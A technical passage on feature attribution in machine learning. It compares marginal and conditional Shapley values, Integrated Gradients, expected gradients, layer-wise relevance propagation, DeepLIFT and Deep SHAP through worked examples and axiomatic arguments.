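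This choice matters for audits. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further to depend less on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, was zero in the second version, but the conditional scores were similar for both. The marginal score correctly showed that the sex entry itself no longer mattered. An auditor could still be misled by it, because other features carry information about sex and the predictions had hardly changed.

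Frye and colleagues also tested marginal and conditional values on data where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all the features were near 0 or all were near 1. In the outliers, 1% of the data, the first five features were near the opposite value from the rest. A tree-based detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation would give those five features the highest scores. Marginal values failed this test for about a quarter of outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed much less often.

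The marginal errors arose because combining a point near 0 with a point near 1 creates a new outlier. The detector correctly flagged these artificial mixtures, but this gave little information about what was unusual in the original point.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that the choice depends on the purpose. They used the example of a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, and held that this explanation should be true to the model. They trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by marginal score and by conditional score, and set up to ten features to the average in each order. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster than the conditional one. The model was linear in the log odds, so a feature's marginal score was exactly the change that this procedure would produce.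 The test confirms that marginal scores suit the task, but the model's linearity made that result almost certain.

Their example of an explanation that should be true to the data came from cancer research. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes, and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they share credit among correlated genes. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments may well prefer conditional scores, since a gene that this particular model ignored could still be a cause. But they also give credit to genes that merely accompany a cause, so a high score only makes a gene a candidate.

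Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation, even if the model doesn't use them. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added BMI to the explanation but not to the model, BMI received credit and the other features' scores became relatively smaller. In the copied-feature example, leaving x2 out of the explanation would raise the conditional score of x1 from 0.25 to 0.5.

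Rozenfeld (2024) replied in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that conditional values treat correlation as causation. A version of the Shapley value that takes causes into account gives (0.5, 0) if x1 causes its copy x2, and (0, 0.5) if x2 causes x1. The conditional result, (0.25, 0.25), is the average of these two incompatible results.

This is a good reason not to read conditional scores as effects, but a weaker objection to reading them as measures of information. Someone who learns that x2 is 1 can predict the output with certainty, whichever feature caused the other. Marginal values describe what would happen to the output if someone changed the model's inputs, while conditional values describe what someone can learn about the output from the features.

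Researchers still disagree, even about which definition is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional definition has "become standard". *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) says much recent work uses the marginal one. An analyst therefore can't rely on readers to assume the definition that an explanation uses.

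### Inputs that could never occur

Despite the causal argument for them, marginal values have a practical weakness because mixing values from different rows can produce impossible inputs, such as a 12-year-old with a driving licence or a handwritten digit with random pixels from other digits. Using a single baseline can also produce unrealistic inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many black pixels as dogs. Masking pixels with black can then distort the explanation of a real dog picture. Explanations that depend on unusual inputs are also open to manipulation.

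The model's behaviour on impossible inputs can change the sign of a score. Rozenfeld's *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) studies a case in which x1 follows a standard normal distribution and x2 is 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise. One model computes x1 + x1x2, and a decision tree that splits on x2 first can match it on all possible data. But where x1 and x2 contradict each other, the tree's output stays constant instead of following the formula. At (−2, 0), both models return −2, compared with an average output of 0.40.

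| Model and value function | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, marginal | −2.70 | 0.30 |
| Tree, marginal | −1.50 | −0.90 |
| Either model, conditional | −1.80 | −0.60 |

The two marginal explanations give x2 opposite signs only because the models behave differently on inputs that cannot exist. Checking completeness would not reveal this problem, because each row sums to −2.40.

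One remedy is to choose background rows that resemble the explained input. Rozenfeld tried this on a model of French motor insurance claims. In the data, a driver's age was strongly related to their bonus-malus rating, a measure of their claims history. Most drivers aged 18 to 23 had ratings near 100, and most drivers over 35 had ratings near 50. Using background rows with the same age as the explained driver avoided unlikely combinations of age and rating. The scores for the rating changed considerably, while those of most other features stayed about the same.

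With this remedy, age cannot receive any credit if every background row has the driver's own age. Rozenfeld restored age's score by crediting it with the differences in average prediction between age groups, assuming that age affects the rating and not the reverse. Without such an assumption, the analyst can still explain how a driver differs from others of the same age.

In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) proposed a compromise called ManifoldShap. It sets the known inputs and draws the others as the marginal value function does, but averages only over the resulting inputs that fall within a realistic region.

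How much this helps depends on the data. Suppose x2 is an imperfect copy of x1 that is wrong one time in ten. The conditional scores for f = x1 at (1, 1) are then (0.3, 0.2). If the analyst counts all four combinations of values as realistic, ManifoldShap gives (0.5, 0), the same as the marginal scores. With an exact copy, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are realistic, and no method can separate the effects of two inputs using only data in which they always change together. ManifoldShap then gives (0.25, 0.25), again crediting the unused feature.

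### The cost of each value function

Single-baseline and marginal values can be computed just by running the model on altered inputs. A conditional average also requires an estimate of how the absent features depend on the known ones, and the known features differ for every coalition.

Exact matches quickly run out. Few people in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall, to use an example from the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues. They describe several alternatives:

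- Average over people with similar values, which requires a definition of similarity.
- Assume a standard distribution, such as a multivariate normal one. This is fast, but biased if the assumption is wrong.
- Train a generative model to fill in the absent features.
- Train a surrogate model to predict the original model's output from any subset of features.

Chen and colleagues consider the last two the most promising, but both add a new model whose errors affect the scores. These errors are hard to measure because the true conditional averages are rarely known outside simulated data. Taufiq and colleagues think the surrogate can be harder to train than the model it helps to explain. The software package *shapr* (2025) provides conditional methods for tabular data in R and Python.

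Exact Shapley values can also be harder to compute under the conditional definition. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the three value functions across several kinds of model. For linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number, single-baseline and marginal Shapley values take polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Computing conditional values for the same models is NP-hard when the features follow the distribution of an actual dataset, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case.

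For tree ensembles that choose a class by voting, all three are hard. This is a practical reason to explain an ensemble's numerical score rather than its final class. For neural networks, even using a single baseline is hard.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied how hard it is to calculate marginal values exactly for networks whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. The calculation takes polynomial time if the width of the layers is limited, but limiting only the number of layers leaves it hard, even at constant depth. They also showed that the calculation for trees and linear models can be split efficiently across many processors.

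These results concern exact values in the worst case. They mean that a fast exact method for neural networks in general is unlikely, whichever value function is used. They are consistent with Verified SHAP, which computed exact values for some small networks, and they do not rule out good estimates from sampling.

### White-box methods need a baseline too

Methods that use a network's gradients still require a choice of baseline. In the earlier example of x1x2 at (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changed IG's scores from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1). Single-baseline Shapley values change in the same way, so the choice between a black-box and a white-box method does not affect the scores in this example.

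The meaning of an all-zero baseline depends on how someone coded the data, so it isn't necessarily neutral. Chen and colleagues' survey includes a linear model that predicts from height, weight and sex. Against an all-zero baseline, a man's sex scores 0 if the code for male is 0, but −10 if the code is 1 in an otherwise equivalent model. IG would give the same two scores, since it agrees with single-baseline Shapley values on linear models. Using the average of each feature as the baseline gives the same score under both codings, although it compares the man with a person who is part male and part female.

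With a single baseline, any feature that equals its baseline value scores zero under IG, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value. A black image is therefore a poor baseline for explaining a picture of a black cat, because the cat's darkest pixels get no credit. Averaging over several baselines reduces this problem for all three methods.

Sundararajan and Najmi note that, between a black baseline and the actual image, IG uses darker versions of the whole image, while single-baseline Shapley values use patchworks of original and black pixels. The darker versions may look more natural, but a network trained on well-lit photographs may not have learned to handle them either.

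### Choosing for tables, images and text

The choice should start from what the explanation is for.

| Purpose | Value function | Data to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Finding what to change to get a different decision | Single baseline or marginal | People who received the desired decision |
| Debugging a model | Marginal | Typical inputs |
| Looking for features that stand in for a protected one | Conditional, beside marginal | The population that the model will affect |
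| Finding which measurements predict an outcome | Conditional | The population under study |

For tabular data, it helps to look for strongly related features before computing scores. If two features are near copies, the analyst can treat them as one. In the copied-feature example, the pair then scores 0.5 under both the marginal and the conditional value function. More generally, the two functions give the same scores whenever the groups of features are independent of each other. If grouping would hide an important distinction, such as that between sex and occupation, it is better to compute both kinds of score. A feature with a low marginal score and a high conditional one probably carries information about features that the model uses.

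The background set should match the comparison the reader has in mind. An older man's predicted risk of death may be high compared with the whole population but ordinary compared with other older men, and the two comparisons will credit different features. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that keeps features such as age at the applicant's own values, so that all the credit goes to features the applicant could change.

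For images, masking whole regions usually makes more sense than masking scattered pixels. Black, the average colour and a blurred copy are all reasonable replacements, but they remove different information. A blurred copy keeps the broad areas of colour, so the scores mostly reflect the effect of fine detail. LIME fills a missing region with the average of neighbouring pixels, which avoids some of the harsh edges that black patches create. If a region scores highly with only one kind of replacement, the replacement may be causing the high score.

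A generative model can fill the gap with something more realistic, which comes closer to a conditional value. But if half of a dog's face remains visible, a good generative model may redraw the hidden half. Hiding that half would then hardly change the output, so it could get a low score even if the classifier relies on it. This is the copied-feature problem again, because the two halves of the face carry much of the same information.

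For text, the simplest approach is to delete words, but deletion can change the meaning as well as remove information. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Deleting whole phrases or sentences tends to leave more natural text. If a prompt lists a patient's symptoms, deleting "fever" leaves it unstated whether the patient has one, while replacing it with "no fever" rules it out. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a doctor could draw different conclusions from them. Sarpong and Commey also list a paraphrase as a possible reference. Because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, comparing the original text with one shows how much the model's output depends on the wording.

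## Integrating gradients from a baseline to the input

Integrated Gradients (IG) scores a feature by averaging the output's gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplying that average by the change in the feature. It improves on gradient times input, a simpler method that uses only the gradient at the input. IG is closely related to the Shapley value, and the two give identical scores on some functions.

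### Why one gradient is not enough

To see what each feature adds to a linear model's output, people often multiply the feature's value by its coefficient. Gradient times input does the same for a neural network, with the gradient in place of the coefficient. Like the gradient alone, it fails where the output has levelled off, a problem called saturation. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

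Gradient times input can also give too much credit. For x1x2 at (1, 1), both gradients are 1, so the scores are (1, 1) and add up to 2 for an output of 1. The method can satisfy completeness for some nonlinear functions, so Sarpong and Commey are slightly too strict in saying that it does so only for linear ones. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), it returns (1, 0), which adds up to the output of 1. Doubling both inputs doubles the minimum, and the gradient stays the same from zero to the input. The same is true of ReLU networks without bias terms. For such functions, gradient times input gives the same scores as IG with a zero baseline.

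### The formula and its conditions

IG uses the points b + α(x − b), where b is the baseline, x is the input and α runs from 0 to 1. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

with the gradient taken at each of those points. In the saturation example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying by the change in x, which is 2, gives the correct score of 1.

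The proof of completeness takes one line:

f(x) − f(b) = ∫₀¹ (d/dα) f(b + α(x − b)) dα = ∫₀¹ Σ (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ dα = Σ IGᵢ

The first step is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the second is the chain rule.

Sundararajan and colleagues' proof of completeness assumes that f is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out that this is not enough, because some continuous functions rise from 0 to 1 with a gradient of zero almost everywhere. They proved completeness for functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. Ordinary ReLU networks satisfy this limit on output change, but decision trees do not, because their output jumps. A tree's gradient is zero between jumps, so IG would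 give every feature a score of zero.

A ReLU network can still fail the condition on the path. The minimum of x1 and x2 has no gradient where the two are equal, and the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists entirely of such points. Software returns scores anyway, because it usually sets the gradient of ReLU at zero to 0. The network x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) then gets scores of (1, 0), while x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1) gets (0, 1), even though both compute the minimum.

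IG scores can also change abruptly near such a tie. At (1, 1.01), IG assigns all the credit for the minimum to x1, but at (1.01, 1) it assigns all of it to x2. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, proved that IG scores can be this sensitive to the input when a network contains ReLU or maximum functions. If the gradient changes gradually, the scores do too.

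### Computing the integral

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced steps along the path. At each step, one forward and one backward pass through the network compute the gradients for all the features, so the amount of computation depends on the number of steps rather than the number of features. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because its output was highly nonlinear.

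Using too few steps can bring back the saturation problem. For the earlier function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), now at x = 20, only the first twentieth of the path has a nonzero gradient. The correct score is 1. With ten steps, the program evaluates the gradient at 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, gets zero every time and returns a score of 0. With 100 steps it returns 0.80, and with 1,000 it returns 0.98.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, and using more steps if they do not. The exact integral always satisfies this equality, a property called completeness. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that any gap is therefore numerical error. Its method avoids this error by using graph networks built from polynomials, for which it can compute the integral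 exactly, apart from rounding.

The check can miss errors that cancel. For x1² − x2² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the correct scores are (1, −1). Approximating the integral with one step, taken at the input, gives (2, −2). Both pairs add up to the correct total, 0. It is safer to also double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change.

IG also needs inputs that can vary continuously. Words cannot, so analysts usually apply it to embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a language model, and add up the scores within each token's vector.

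Some tasks have an obvious baseline. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains why a bank's forecast changed between two runs. The inputs to the earlier run serve as the baseline, so the scores add up to the change in the forecast. For differentiable forecasting systems, the paper describes IG as needing much less computation than exact Shapley values.

Scores like these can expose faults in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a target such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores, even though they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to the network's design. It did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same numbers and kinds of bonds contributed identically.

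### The edges and the diagonal of a cube

IG and the Shapley value are both path methods, which move the input from the baseline to its actual values and credit each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes. Completeness holds for any reasonably smooth path, so the credits always add up to the same total, but the path determines how that total is divided among the features.

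Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the product x1x2 on paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If x1 is on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical one, the score of x1 is the area under the path and the score of x2 is the area above it. Moving along the bottom edge of the square and then up the side gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1. Moving up first and then across reverses these scores, and the straight line gives each variable 1/2.

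With n features, the square becomes an n-dimensional cube. Each order of adding features corresponds to a path along the cube's edges, and the Shapley value for a single baseline is the average over all n! of these paths. IG follows the cube's diagonal instead. For the product, the average of the two edge paths happens to equal the result for the diagonal. Other functions give different results, as these examples with a zero baseline show:

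| Function and input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| x1x2 at (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x1²x2 at (1, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) | (180, 36) | (170, 46) |

For the minimum, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) consists of the points (α, 3α). The smaller value is always x1, so the gradient is (1, 0), and multiplying by the changes of 1 and 3 gives attributions of (1, 0). Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum at (5, 1), but this appears to be a mistake. The output stays at 0 until both features have been added, so each gets 1/2, matching the original IG paper's Shapley values for (1, 3).

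For x1²x2 at (1, 1), the gradient at (α, α) is 2α² for x1 and α² for x2. Integrating from α = 0 to α = 1 gives attributions of 2/3 and 1/3. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the output is 0 unless both features are present.

For the cube of the sum, both gradients equal 3(6α)², which averages 36 over the path. Multiplying by the inputs, 5 and 1, gives integrated-gradients attributions of 180 and 36. The Shapley values use the output for each subset of inputs, which is 125 for x1 alone, 1 for x2 alone and 216 for both. So x1 adds 125 if it comes first and 215 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the average, 170. The remaining 46 goes to x2.

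Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a rule that explains the results for polynomials. When several features multiply together, the Shapley value splits the term equally among them, whereas IG splits it in proportion to their exponents. At (5, 1), the cube expands into four terms:

- x1³ = 125, which both methods credit to x1.
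- 3x1²x2 = 75, which IG splits 50 and 25, and the Shapley value 37.5 each.
- 3x1x2² = 15, which IG splits 5 and 10, and the Shapley value 7.5 each.
- x2³ = 1, which both methods credit to x2.

The same rule explains why the methods agree on x1x2 + x3 from the KernelSHAP example. No feature has an exponent above 1, so both give attributions of (3, 3, 4) at the input (2, 3, 4).

### From Shapley to IG in small steps

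The Shapley value switches each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one move. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a variant in which each feature changes in m small steps and each step counts as a separate player. A feature's score is the sum of the Shapley values of its steps. In a random order of many small steps, the features advance at roughly the same rate, so most paths stay close to the diagonal. For a smooth function, the scores converge to those of IG as m grows. Economists call this limit the Aumann–Shapley value.

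For x1²x2 at (1, 1), the score of x2 works out as (2m + 1)/(6m), and x1 gets the rest:

| Steps per feature | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| Limit (IG) | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, turned this idea into a method for explaining how a change to the input alters a decision, such as whether to grant a loan. The method separates the effect of each feature alone from the joint effect of each group of features, then uses small steps to divide each joint effect among the features in the group. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for tree ensembles, where IG fails. But with m steps per feature, a group of k features requires outputs at (m + 1)ᵏ points. For ten steps, that is 1,331 points for three features and nearly 1.8 million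 for six. For larger groups, the method has to sample.

Belahcen and Mussard test their method on the function x1x2² + x3. The method approaches a split of 1/3 and 2/3 for the joint effect of x1 and x2, while the Shapley value stays at 1/2 each, which they call a permanent bias in the Shapley value. But their "ground truth" is the integral along the diagonal, which is what IG computes. The test therefore confirms that the method converges to IG, but it can't show that IG's split is right.

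Their results on real data have a similar limitation. In a heart disease model, three features had a joint effect of 0.0103 on the predicted probability. Splitting this effect equally gives cholesterol 0.0034, while using small steps gives it −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive score a sign error, but both splits add up correctly and no independent evidence favours either. The figures also leave out the effect of cholesterol alone, so they do not show whether lowering it would reduce the predicted risk.

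The choice between the two ways of splitting joint effects often makes little practical difference. They ranked the features differently for only 17 of 138 rejected applicants in a German credit dataset. In another test, Belahcen and Mussard changed the pixels of a handwritten 1 into those of a 7, starting with the highest-scoring ones. It took four pixels to bring the predicted probability of a 7 to at least 0.5 using the small-step scores, five using the equal-split scores, and 14 when pixels were ranked by how much their brightness changed.

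### Averaging over baselines

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, extended IG to a whole background set. Their method, expected gradients, is the average of IG over baselines from the data. Computing a full integral for each baseline would be slow, so they sample the baseline and the position on the path together:

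1. Draw a random row b from the data and a random α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at b + α(x − b) and multiply it by x − b.
3. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

The exact scores add up to the output minus the average output over the data. For x1x2 at (1, 1), suppose the baseline is equally likely to be (0, 0) or (1, 0). IG's scores for the two baselines are (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), which average to (1/4, 3/4). Scores estimated from a limited sample will not match the total exactly, so the gap gives some indication of the sampling error, which it does not in KernelSHAP.

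Some software calls the method GradientSHAP, a name that can mislead. Sarpong and Commey describe it as an estimator of the expected Shapley value, but this is true only where IG and the Shapley value agree. For x1²x2 at (1, 1) with every baseline at zero, the scores approach (2/3, 1/3) as the number of samples grows, but the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2).

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on 18 measures of how well the scores identified important features in simulated data, and expected gradients did better on 17. The margins were small. On one measure, expected gradients scored 3.73, IG 3.67 and plain gradients 0.10. The researchers reported a very low p-value, but their test treated the measures as independent even though all of them came from the same simulated dataset. The result is better evidence for integrating gradients than for averaging over baselines.

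Expected gradients was meant mainly to shape explanations during training. Erion and colleagues trained an image classifier with a penalty for giving neighbouring pixels very different attribution scores. One random baseline per image was enough at each training step, because the errors averaged out over many steps. The model was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one on very noisy images, but accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%.

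### Do the axioms settle the choice?

IG and single-baseline Shapley values both satisfy completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. They also satisfy affine scale invariance, which means that switching a feature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, in both the data and the model, leaves the scores unchanged. Sundararajan and Najmi use one further axiom to single out each method:

- Demand monotonicity singles out the Shapley value. If the output never falls when a feature increases, then raising that feature in the explained input must not lower its score.
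- Proportionality singles out IG. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, then the scores must be proportional to the features' values.

Each method violates the other's axiom. The Shapley scores for the cube of the sum, 170 and 46, are not in the ratio 5 to 1. IG violates demand monotonicity in the bicycle example. With two frames and one pair of wheels, it gives the wheels all the credit for the one bicycle. Two more pairs of wheels let the workshop make two bicycles, but IG's credit for the wheels drops from 1 to 0. Their Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 1.

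These uniqueness results also needed repair because, as Lundstrom and colleagues found, they rely on cost-sharing theorems that assume costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall when a feature increases, so its scores must be allowed to be negative. The same problem undermines the original IG paper's claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance.

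Lundstrom and colleagues fixed this by adding an axiom that forbids negative scores if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output. The remaining methods, which include IG and the Shapley value, are averages over paths on which no feature moves back towards its baseline value.

The original paper also claimed that IG is the only path method that treats symmetric features equally. Lerma and Lucas gave a counterexample. The symmetry condition applies only when two features have equal baselines and equal actual values, so the path can bend in all other cases. They called their bent path artificial and saw no reason to prefer it to a straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn ruled out such paths by adding affine scale invariance. Rescaling can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input that differs from it in every feature into all ones. Symmetry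 requires a straight path between those two points, so the path must be straight in the original units too.

This argument excludes the Shapley value only because it considers one path at a time. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify that restriction on the grounds that a single path takes less computation. They also proved that IG is the only method satisfying certain other sets of axioms, which do not assume a single path. One set includes the condition that if one feature's gradient is never larger than another's, its score per unit of change must be no larger either. In the cube of the sum, the gradients are always equal, so the scores per unit must be equal too. IG gives 36 for both, while the Shapley value gives 34 and 46. Another characterization assumes the split by exponents directly, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who prefers equal shares.

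Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best, and they concede that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. It makes sense when the features are amounts of the same thing, such as money from different investors, but can produce strange results when they are not. Suppose one feature adds 4 to a logit that starts at 0 and another subtracts 3, so the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73. Under proportionality, IG must divide this rise of 0.23 in the ratio 4 to −3, which gives scores of 0.92 and −0.69. But no feature can raise a probability of 0.50 by 0.92. The first feature raises it by 0.48 if it is added first and by 0.68 if it is added second, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.58. With the logit as the target, IG and the Shapley value both give scores of 4 and −3.

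## Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a network's output and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among the units that fed into it until the scores reach the inputs. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it divides the changes in units' values from a baseline run to the actual run. Both methods divide credit one operation at a time, so they can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

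### The epsilon rule on a small network

The LRP literature uses the word "relevance" for these scores. Its conservation principle requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the output, while completeness concerns only the inputs. Many ways of dividing relevance satisfy this principle. For language models, the usual choice is the epsilon rule, which divides a unit's relevance in proportion to the terms in its weighted sum:

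Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) ] × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of these terms plus a constant, unit j's bias. The small positive number ε prevents division by zero. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged.

Consider a network with two hidden units and no bias terms:

- h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = 2h1 − 3h2

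At the input (2, 1), h1 is 5 and h2 is 1, so the output is 10 − 3 = 7. If ε is small enough to ignore, h1 receives a relevance of 10 and h2 a relevance of −3. The weighted sum in h1 is 4 + 1, so four-fifths of its relevance goes to x1 and one-fifth to x2. The sum in h2 is 2 − 1, so x1 receives twice h2's relevance and x2 receives h2's relevance with the sign reversed.

| Hidden unit | Its relevance | Passed to x1 | Passed to x2 |
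|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| h2 | −3 | −6 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 5 |

Most of the credit that x2 receives comes from holding down h2, which counts against the output.

The division becomes unstable when large terms nearly cancel. If a unit's terms are 100 and −99 and its relevance is 1, the rule passes back 100 and −99. Setting ε to 1 halves these to 50 and −49.5, but they then add up to only 0.5. A larger ε therefore makes the scores more stable but passes back less of the relevance.

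Other rules conserve relevance but divide it differently. The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive terms. Doubling the positive terms in the first layer of the example doesn't change how h1's relevance is divided, but h2's terms become 4 and −1, so h2 passes back −4 and 1. The final scores are (4, 3) instead of (2, 5). Both pairs add up to 7 but rank the two inputs in opposite orders, so an LRP explanation is incomplete without the name of its rule.

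### When the rule equals gradient times input

The gradient of the example network at (2, 1) is (1, 5). Multiplying it by the inputs gives (2, 5), the same scores as the epsilon rule. The match holds for any network of linear layers and ReLUs when ε is negligible, because a ReLU's output divided by its input equals its gradient, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. If such a network has no bias terms, the epsilon rule also matches IG from a zero baseline. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) point out in *XAI for Transformers* that gradient times input can itself be written as a rule for passing relevance from layer to layer.

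LRP and gradient times input give different results with smoother activation functions. Many language models use the SiLU, which multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. At z = 2, the SiLU's output is 1.76 and its gradient is 1.09. Gradient times input therefore assigns 2.18 to z, which is more than the output. LRP replaces the gradient with the ratio of output to input, so it assigns z the same value as the output, 1.76.

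Bias terms break the link with IG and also stop the input scores from adding up to the output. Suppose h1 becomes ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1). At (2, 1), h1 is 4 and the output is 5. The epsilon rule still returns (2, 5), which adds up to 7, because the bias term receives the remaining −2. Bach and colleagues' original method counts each bias term as an extra unit with an activation of 1, so the total including the bias scores still equals the output. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest setting all the biases to zero and checking whether the input scores add up to the output. For transformers, the check also requires rules that conserve relevance in every layer.

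### DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

DeepLIFT runs the network on both a baseline and the input, and gives each connection a multiplier. A multiplier is the contribution to a change in output divided by the change in input that caused it. For a linear step, it is the weight. For a ReLU under DeepLIFT's basic rule, it is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. The method multiplies these numbers along each route through the network, adds the products from all the routes, and multiplies the sum by the change in the feature.

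In the network with the bias term, take (0, 0) as the baseline. The input to h1's ReLU rises from −1 to 4 and its output from 0 to 4, so its multiplier is 4/5. h2's multiplier is 1. The overall multiplier for x1 is 2 × 4/5 × 2 − 3 × 1 × 1 = 0.2, and for x2 it is 2 × 4/5 × 1 + 3 × 1 × 1 = 4.6. Multiplying these by the input changes of 2 and 1 gives scores of (0.4, 4.6), which add up to the output of 5.

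Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with the reference activations of all neurons fixed at zero. Running the network on an input of zeros gives different references, because the bias term makes the input to h1's ReLU −1. With that reference, DeepLIFT's multiplier for the ReLU is 4/5, whereas LRP measures from zero and uses 4/4.

Deep SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's extension of DeepLIFT. It computes exact Shapley values for small parts of the network, turns them into multipliers, and combines the multipliers as DeepLIFT does. The parts are easy to handle if they are linear, take only one input, or select a maximum. Lundberg and Lee present the result as an approximation. It is exact for a linear network with independent features, but a ReLU network can be far from linear:

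| Method, with a zero baseline where one is needed | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (epsilon rule) or gradient times input | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP or IG | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The Shapley value divides the credit equally because the output is 0 when either input is present alone. Deep SHAP does not account for this because it runs the network only on the baseline and the full input, never on (2, 0) or (0, 1), and treats each ReLU as a straight line between its values at those two points. Anyone who needs the Shapley values of the whole network should therefore check a few Deep SHAP results against KernelSHAP.

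Deep SHAP's scores can also depend on how the network computes a function. If a network outputs the larger of its two inputs, x1 = 5 and x2 = 4, the Shapley values against a baseline of zero are (3, 2). Deep SHAP returns these scores if the network uses a maximum layer, but it returns (5, 0) if the network computes the same function as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

DeepLIFT matches IG in the table because the network has only one hidden layer. Along IG's straight path, the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate, so the ReLU's average gradient equals the multiplier. With more layers, the methods can differ, as in the earlier example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) at (3, 1) received (2, −1) from DeepLIFT and (1.5, −0.5) from IG. The inner ReLU for x1 has an average slope of 2/3 and the outer one has a slope of 1, and DeepLIFT multiplies these to get a multiplier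 of 2/3. IG instead averages the product of the two gradients along the path, which gives 1/2 because both ReLUs are active together for only half of it.

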